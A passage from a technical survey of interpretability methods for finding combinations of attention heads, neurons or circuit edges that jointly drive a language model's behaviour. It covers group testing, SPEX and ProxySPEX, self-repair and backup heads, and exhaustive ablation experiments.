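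2. **Identify a combination that is alone in its bin.** The researcher repeats all the runs with one extra pool masked. If that pool contains any member of the combination, the bin's value falls to zero, and otherwise it stays the same. Each extra pool therefore acts as an ordinary group test, and a standard decoder can work out the members. A value in between reveals that the bin holds several combinations.
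3. **Separate the combinations that share a bin.** The researcher uses several different choices of the b pools. A combination identified under one choice can be subtracted from its bins under the others, which may leave another combination alone.

Finding K combinations of at most t inputs among n takes on the order of K·t·log n runs, and the researcher can choose them all in advance. For ten pairs among 1,024 components, that is 200 runs before constant factors. The proof assumes that the combinations are scattered at random. It allows t to grow with n up to about n^0.41, because it relies on a result for ordinary group testing in which masking becomes the limiting factor above that point. In simulations with 1,000 inputs and 100 combinations of any size, the more general version of the algorithm needed on the order of 100,000 runs.

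This method is unsuitable for attention heads because it turns off too many at once and is too sensitive to noise. With eight pools of a suitable size for pairs, an average run would ablate more than 70% of the model. Calculating the term for a set of s components means adding and subtracting 2^s measurements, so an error of 4 points per measurement becomes 8 points for a pair and about 23 for a set of five. Kang and colleagues prove that a version of their method tolerates noise, but they add the noise to the values in the bins, not to the measurements. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, says that the algorithm fails in practice because it amplifies noise.

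### SPEX and the Fourier transform

SPEX replaces the Möbius transform with a Fourier transform, whose terms are averages over all possible tests and so do not amplify noise. Each component counts as +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off, and the term for a set is multiplied by the product of its members' signs. For the redundant pair, the measured lead is

3.4 + 1.5a + 1.5b − 1.4ab,

where a and b are now +1 or −1. With both heads on, this gives 5.0, and with both off it gives −1. Each head has a large term of its own, although ablating it alone changes the lead by only 0.2. This is because a Fourier term averages over tests in which the other head is off half the time, just as the regression coefficient does at p = 1/2.

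Like the sparse Möbius transform, SPEX collects the terms in bins and identifies a term that dominates its bin. To do this, it repeats the runs with chosen groups of components switched to the opposite state. A term changes sign if the group contains an odd number of its members. The groups come from an error-correcting code, so the pattern of signs identifies the term's members even when smaller terms in the same bin make some signs wrong.

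The simplest decoder in the SPEX paper rounds each measured ratio to plus or minus, which the paper says "destroys valuable information". A ratio close to zero could easily have had the other sign, but after rounding it looks as certain as any other. SPEX therefore keeps the sizes and tries changing the least certain signs first. A researcher who records each ablation test only as positive or negative loses the same kind of information about results near the cut-off.

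With its standard settings, SPEX needs 43,008 runs for about 1,000 inputs, which would take five days at ten seconds per run. On film reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, it explained 71% of the variation in a model's sentiment score using about 82 terms on average, compared with 59% for the best methods that score each word separately. These tests masked words, sentences or parts of images. Each run masks about half the inputs, which disrupts many texts less than removing half the heads disrupts a language model.

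### ProxySPEX and its boosted trees

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs about tenfold by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a large combination has a strong Fourier term, smaller combinations of its members usually do too. They checked this on 20 examples each of sentiment analysis and image captioning. On average, more than 80% of the sets made by leaving one member out of a strong combination were also among the strongest.

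The method has three main steps:

1. The researcher runs the model on random selections of components, each on or off with equal probability.
2. A program fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. A decision tree divides the tests by one component at a time, for example first by whether A is off and then, among those tests, by whether B is off. Boosting adds many small trees, each fitted to the errors that the previous ones left.
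3. The program converts the trees into Fourier terms and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough in the paper's examples.

A tree usually first splits the data where that reduces the error most, so it finds a pair easily only if at least one member has an effect on average. If half the components are off, each member of a redundant pair has an average effect of half the joint effect, J, which is easy to detect. If only 2% are off, the average effect is 2% of J, and the tree has the same difficulty as linear regression.

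ProxySPEX does less well when interactions are not hierarchical. Butler and colleagues tested it on an artificial function with ten random sets of five inputs, where each set had a Fourier term but none of its smaller subsets did. Boosted trees approximated this function much less faithfully. Each of these terms depends on whether an odd or even number of the set's members are off, like the cancelling components in the earlier toy network. In contrast, if a minimal ablation set has an effect only when the complete set is ablated, all its subsets have Fourier terms of equal size, which makes it perfectly hierarchical. The experiment therefore does not test sets whose members matter only together, which is the most important case here. The Fourier terms of such a set do get smaller as the set grows, from J/4 for a pair to J/32 for a set of five.

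### The experiment on attention heads

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, using 231 multiple-choice questions on US history from the MMLU benchmark. They examined the first three layers, layers 14 to 16 and the last three layers separately. Each group of three layers has 96 heads, so a random test ablated about 48, close to the limit of 51 used earlier. About a quarter of the tests ablated both heads in any given pair from the same group.

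For each group of layers, they ran 5,000 tests on 120 of the questions, which took about two and a half hours. They then used the fitted model to choose a set number of heads to keep in the group, and measured accuracy on the other 111 questions. They compared this with Lasso, fitted to the same kind of data, and with the best of 5,000 random selections. ProxySPEX gave the highest accuracy for all three groups at every number of retained heads tested. With only 111 questions, however, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so small differences between the methods could be due to chance.

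In the fitted models, interactions in the later layers accounted for more of the variation in accuracy, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Part of this may be due to how Butler and colleagues removed the heads. After zeroing some heads in a layer, they scaled up the combined output of the rest to compensate. If half the heads were off, the output of the other half doubled. Removing one head therefore changed the contribution of the remaining heads in its layer, which creates an interaction even if the heads work independently.

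### Whether finding heads requires interactions

Bair and colleagues conclude that modelling interactions is unnecessary for finding the heads behind an ability. When they ran ProxySPEX on layers 14 to 16 with 500 tests and ablated the five maths heads it selected, the score fell by 41.9 points. Ablating the heads selected by their own method, which searched the whole model, lowered the score by 41.1 points with 300 tests and 34.1 with 100. They gave ProxySPEX only a tenth of its original number of tests, which they attribute to limited computing resources. ProxySPEX also had an easier search, since those three layers contain both of the main maths heads.

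The two papers ask different questions, as the table shows.

| | Bair and colleagues | Butler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | find five heads whose loss does the most damage | keep accuracy high with many heads removed |
| Heads searched at once | 1,024 | 96 |
| Heads ablated per test | about 20 | about 48 |
| Tests | 100 to 300 | 5,000 for each group of layers |
| Task | school maths | US history questions |

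Interactions can matter for the second aim and not the first. For example, suppose heads A and B are redundant, with a joint effect of 40 points and no effect individually, and C has an effect of 15 points by itself. If half the heads are off in each test, linear regression gives A and B coefficients of −20 and C a coefficient of −15. This ranking correctly identifies A and B as the two heads to ablate for the most damage. But if the researcher wants to keep two of the three heads with the least damage, the same ranking leads them to remove C, which loses 15 points. With interactions in the model, they would remove A or B and lose nothing.

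The results are therefore compatible. Bair and colleagues' experiments support using linear regression to find heads with large effects of their own, and it is enough for that purpose. Their conclusion does not extend to heads that matter only together, because with pools of 20 the regression would give A and B coefficients of only −0.8 and rank C far above them. ProxySPEX's success at pruning also does not show that it can find such pairs in a whole model. Neither paper tested its method on a pair of heads already known to be redundant.

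The number of tests is also a problem for a search of the whole model. Butler and colleagues suggest that it should grow roughly as n log₂ n. For 96 heads, 5,000 tests are about eight times n log₂ n, and the same multiple for 1,024 heads is about 81,000 tests, each with half the model ablated. Searching a few layers at a time keeps the pools small enough, but the three groups they examined contain only 2.6% of all pairs of heads. Searching every group of three neighbouring layers would take 150,000 tests and cover only 15% of the pairs, and a head and its substitute may be too far apart to fall in the same group.

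## What measured ablations show about real networks

The methods described so far require that few components matter to a behaviour, that the behaviour responds roughly monotonically to ablation, and that there are few minimal ablation sets. Only measurement can show whether trained networks meet these conditions. Since 2022, researchers have ablated many groups of components, mostly for other purposes. Their results give fairly good evidence that few components matter, partial evidence of monotonicity, and almost no evidence that minimal sets are few.

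### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small while working out by hand how the model solves the Mary-and-John task. Their circuit has 26 attention heads. A complete check would have meant ablating all 67 million subsets of them, so the team sampled subsets in three ways, as Senthil Kumar recounts in *Circuit Condensation* (2026). In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that when they ablated a layer, later layers made up for part of the loss. They called this the Hydra effect, and the general term is now self-repair.

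Self-repair is usually incomplete. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so a partial repair rarely hides one of them. But they also found cases where the repair was complete or overshot, and they warn that self-repair can put borderline components on the wrong side of a cut-off. A researcher who records the lead can still see a dip after a partial repair, but not after a complete one.

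Backups also occur in models other than GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues tried their method on eight other models from six families. In every one, adding the heads the method selected completed a circuit better than adding the same number of random heads.

### Compensation in small and large models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured how self-repair changes with model size. They gave the Mary-and-John task to six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. The intact models had leads of about 4 to 5 for the right name. In each model, the researchers zeroed heads that retrieve the name until they had removed about 0.8 of the lead, counting only what those heads write directly to the output. They then measured how far the lead actually fell. In another run, they held the main compensating heads at their normal outputs so they could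 not respond.

| Model size (parameters) | Removed directly | Fall in the lead | Fall with compensating heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, the lead rose slightly after the ablation. In the largest, about two thirds of the loss reached the output. (The last column can exceed the first because holding heads fixed also affects later layers.)

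Much of the difference comes from copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of whichever name the model is about to predict. When the retrieving heads are off, there is less to suppress, so the copy-suppression heads subtract less. This alone offset about 73% of the direct loss in the smallest model, where that loss was 0.5, but only a little over 10% in the largest. The rest of the compensation comes mainly from backup heads. One head accounted for 90% of the helpful response at 1 billion parameters, but it took 34 heads to reach that share at 12 billion.

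Larger models are therefore easier to search in one respect, since ablating the main heads visibly impairs the behaviour. But if removing the behaviour completely also requires ablating most of 34 backups, the minimal ablation set is far too large for any method that looks for pairs or triples. Results from small models may also not hold for large ones. All these figures come from a single task with fixed sentence templates.

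### Counterweights that look like backups

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the parts of a network that compensate for an ablated component were already opposing it, and that ablation removes what they oppose rather than switching them on. The researchers asked four models whether factual statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers gradually shifted the signal in these neurons from its normal value, through a neutral midpoint, to its value on the opposite statement, and measured what other parts of the model contributed at each step.

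Of the 81 downstream neurons and other directions examined, 68 changed in proportion to the signal, 52 against it and 16 with it. Straight lines fitted to three settings also predicted the settings in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also changed in proportion to the signal, all against it.

Suppose a neuron contributes 0.5 − s to the lead, where s is the strength of the signal from head A. With A on, s is 1 and the neuron lowers the lead by 0.5, so ablating the neuron helps. With A off, s is 0 and the neuron raises the lead by 0.5, so ablating it as well does further damage. The same neuron is therefore an inhibitor in one pool and a backup in another, like the hybrid items in Bui and colleagues' framework. In this example, it switches roles at a known point, s = 0.5.

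The rule also helps explain why the choice of replacement value matters so much. Zero, an average and a value from another prompt each change the signal by a different amount, so the same counterweight can look weak under one and strong under another.

### How often more ablation restores a prediction

Repeated halving assumes a monotone response, meaning that once a prediction has changed, it stays changed as more components are ablated. Oskin (2026) tested this assumption in *Through the Looking Glass*, using single neurons and single channels of attention heads as the components. Oskin ranked the components that accounted for most of each prediction, then ablated the top one, the top two, and so on. Oskin also searched the same lists by halving and compared the results.

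| Model | Predictions that changed at some point | Share of these that stayed changed | Halving found the shortest prefix | Largest error, in components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's model, built like GPT-2 small | 25 of 39 | 72% | 84% | 4 |
| The same with a sigmoid activation | 37 of 38 | 89% | 100% | 0 |
| GPT-2 small | 31 of 33 | 84% | 94% | 16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29 of 32 | 83% | 90% | 25 |

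Monotonicity failed for about one in six of the predictions that changed. Halving failed less often, because it tests only a few prefixes and goes wrong only if the original prediction has returned at one of them. When it did go wrong, it found a prefix that was too long. The last component of that prefix still changes the outcome, but the proof that the whole recorded set is minimal no longer applies. A researcher should therefore check the final set by switching each member back on in turn, which takes one test per member. Results might also be worse for a list of all 1,024 heads in arbitrary order than for Oskin's ranked lists.

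Keep-only tests were less reliable. In Llama-3.2-1B, keeping four sets of increasing size preserved the prediction in 12%, 12%, 0% and 38% of cases. Oskin attributes this to ablating everything else, which pushes the model far from its normal working conditions by an amount that depends on the set. This is a problem for the method of finding a single joint cause by leaving each pool on and ablating the rest, because every test in that method is keep-only.

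The same work also suggests that a prediction depends on few components. Oskin's main model has about 46,000 components, and a typical prediction changed once the top 13 were turned off. Eight components were enough to produce the prediction when Oskin zeroed all the others at that position in the text, but in 115 attempts, eight random components were never enough. In twelve models from other developers, with up to seven billion parameters, the sufficient set had two to 16 components.

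### Every subset of 12 neurons

Yavuz's exhaustive tests are the most complete record of how a group of components behaves in a pretrained language model. The model answered two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character in The Lion King. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons, six by their measured effect and six by a gradient estimate. Each test set some of these neurons to the values they take when the model answers only the first step. In the Lion King example, the first step is to identify the main character, and the answer flipped if it changed from Scar to Simba.

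Replacing all 12 neurons flipped 28 of the 32 combinations of model and question. Replacing 12 random neurons never flipped any.

| Model | Flipped by all 12 | Size of the smallest flipping set, by question | Questions with two minimal sets that share no neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 7 of 10 |
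| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 7 of 8 |

One or two neurons were enough in half of the 28 cases, but 13 cases needed at least four. If sets of heads were equally large, the limit on pool size would make testing them all impractical, because covering every set of four among 1,024 heads takes at least 182,000 pools of 51 heads.

Disjoint alternatives were common when the model's confidence was low. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a lead below 4, and in four of the 13 cases with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs confirmation.

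The sum of the single-neuron effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation in the effects of combinations, depending on the model. On average, a combination had about 80% of the effect predicted by the sum. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs departed from additivity by more than the noise threshold. Ablating two redundant neurons together would do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, but there is little sign of this here. Most of these answers therefore needed several neurons because the lead was large compared with any one neuron's effect.

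Yavuz favoured neurons that matter individually, which limits this conclusion because, as Yavuz acknowledges, the selection may miss neurons that act only in combination. The replacement values also added information, rather than only removing it. Replacing all 12 neurons typically lowered the score for Scar or its equivalent by 3.7 and raised the score for Simba or its equivalent by 4.1. Removing information without adding any might require larger sets of neurons.

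### How a cut-off creates hundreds of minimal sets

In Yavuz's earlier experiment, on capital cities, the neurons' effects simply added up, so the number of minimal sets depended on the yes-or-no cut-off. Yavuz first counted a subset as effective if ablating it cut the model's lead by half. No subset qualified, since ablating all 12 neurons cut the lead by only 27%. Yavuz then lowered the cut-off to half of the full group's effect, and each question had between 15 and 306 minimal sets.

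The sum of the single-neuron effects explained 99% of the variation across all 4,096 subsets, and no pair interacted measurably. The 306 minimal sets therefore don't correspond to separate mechanisms. There are so many only because many combinations of the 12 effects have a total that just passes the threshold. If all 12 neurons had the same effect, any six would reach half the total, giving 924 minimal sets.

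Complex group testing would treat each of those sets as a separate unknown. For 924 unrelated sets of six among 1,024 heads, the counting bound is about 38,900 tests. The bound falls to 92 if the researcher knows that the sets come from 12 interchangeable heads. Once the neurons are known, a researcher who records the lead itself can predict nearly every combination from 12 single ablations.

The minimal sets also depend on the replacement value. Zeros changed the lead, but values from other capital questions barely did, so with those values there would be hardly any effect to attribute to sets of these neurons. But in Qwen3-1.7B, when Yavuz selected neurons for the two-step questions by zeroing, zeros and values from other questions did about equal damage.

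### Circuits small enough to test completely

Circuits in ordinary models usually have too many edges to test exhaustively. Senthil Kumar's method retrains the model so that the behaviour depends on fewer edges. It repeatedly removes the least important edges and trains a small set of added weights to reproduce the original model's output through the remaining edges. If accuracy or general language ability falls too much, it undoes the last removal. Across four tasks and eight models, this produced circuits of 3 to 1,976 edges. These circuits describe the retrained models rather than the originals, although the two gave the same answer on about 96% of test examples.

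Ablating a whole circuit removed the behaviour. On the Mary-and-John task, accuracy fell from 99% to 52%, close to chance, while ablating the same number of random edges left it at 98%. The effect of ablating a single edge depended on the circuit's size. In circuits of up to eight edges, typically every edge was individually necessary, meaning that ablating it alone lowered accuracy by at least five points. In the largest circuit, which completes the documentation of Python code, no edge was individually necessary. In comparable circuits from the original models, the median share of individually necessary edges was also zero. A search that ablates one edge at a time would therefore miss most of the edges in these circuits.

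Senthil Kumar also ablated 169,476 pairs of edges over 48 runs and found interacting pairs in every circuit. The typical edge interacted with about seven others. However, two edges can interact without being substitutes for each other. For example, if a circuit is a chain of three edges, ablating any one of them might lower accuracy from 100% to zero. Ablating two would also lower it by 100 points, which is less than the 200-point sum of their separate effects, so the pair counts as interacting even though neither edge can replace the other.

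It was possible to try every subset of edges in 19 circuits of up to 13 edges. Eleven of these contained no smaller circuit that worked. The worst of the other eight had 12 edges when three were enough, so removing edges greedily can leave many that the behaviour does not need.

Pairs of components deviate from additivity in unmodified models too. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of pairs of heads and pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 small while measuring gender bias. Some pairs had more effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and others had less. To find influential sets without testing combinations, they give each component a variable that blends its own output with its replacement. They adjust all the variables by gradient descent, with a growing penalty that pushes each blend towards only one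 of the two. On GPT-2 medium, this method was 229 times as fast as greedy search and nearly as effective. It also did better than choosing the components with the largest single effects. Unlike pooled testing, it needs access to the model's gradients.

### Several circuits for the same behaviour

A behaviour can also have many circuits that work equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) enumerated every candidate circuit in very small networks and found 85 with perfect accuracy in a network that computes XOR. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran ACDC on five larger models, all from the Pythia family, with common and rare words, and found 75 circuits for copying a sequence. The circuits differed even between repeated runs on the same kind of word. Yet edges that appeared only in circuits for one kind of word also improved performance on the other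 kinds.

A network can have different circuits for the same behaviour without being redundant. Under a monotone response, ablating a single component that belongs to every minimal circuit removes the behaviour, however much the rest of those circuits varies. The copying circuits shared a core that recovered nearly all of their performance in most models, which suggests that much of the variation lies in edges that hardly matter. Every minimal ablation set has at least two members exactly when no component belongs to every minimal circuit. To find out whether that is the case, a researcher has to ablate the shared part, not just list circuits, and see whether the behaviour survives.

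### How well each response model fits

The simplest model, in which any one component is enough, fits the smallest condensed circuits. It also fits eight of Yavuz's 28 cases, at least for the single neuron that flipped the answer in each. It fails for large circuits, where most edges have no clear effect alone.

The threshold model captures how effects build up as more components are ablated, but it treats components as interchangeable, and real ones are too unequal for that. No threshold on up to 12 interchangeable neurons gives exactly 306 minimal sets, so at least one of Yavuz's capital questions does not fit the model. A weighted sum fits much better, and it is the best-supported description in these data for neurons that have individual effects. It still needs negative weights for heads that work against the right answer, and it does not capture dormant backups.

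There is little evidence for separate parallel pathways. Yavuz found disjoint flipping sets in 17 cases. These are compatible with pathways of two or more components, but near-additive effects explain them more simply. Known circuits for the same behaviour also tend to share edges, whereas the theorems for pathways require the pathways to be separate.

Specific combinations naturally describe main heads and their backups, the case that single ablations miss most completely. But the measured compensation is graded, and the number of backup heads rose from 1 in a model with 1 billion parameters to 34 in one with 12 billion. Where effects add up, the list of combinations is long and uninformative. Complex group testing is therefore best kept for what a regression on single effects leaves unexplained.

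### Direct uses of group testing so far

No published study appears to have run a threshold or complex group-testing design on the components of a neural network. Researchers have used related methods, including ProxySPEX and the compressed sensing of Bair and colleagues, and some have arrived at parts of group testing independently, as Oskin did with search by halving.

Another comes from *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for heads whose ablation makes a model talk like a person with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. The method ranks heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, then ablates them cumulatively from the top of the list until a classifier detects the disorder. It then switches heads back on as long as the classifier still detects it. This succeeded in 38 of 42 settings, whereas trying random sets of heads and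 refining the best ones succeeded in 23. The search stops at once if one head is enough, so it returns several heads only when no single head was enough. However, ablation here makes the target behaviour appear, and ablating too much turns aphasic speech into gibberish, so the response is not monotone.

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) comes closest to using a fixed group-testing plan for heads. It studies three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Quirke zeroed 32 heads at a time in 256 tests, then eight at a time in 1,024 tests, and used a sparse regression to estimate each head's effect. The regression recovered the strongest head for arithmetic in one model and for questions about digits in another, but it did not recover all the groups of five heads that one-at-a-time ablation had identified. Quirke also tested all 31 combinations within each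 group of five. The effect came mainly from one head in some groups but required several heads in others.

Neither set of pooled tests was likely to reveal a redundant pair. If the pools were random, a given pair of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads would have about a 21% chance of being switched off together at least once in the first set and about a 5% chance in the second.
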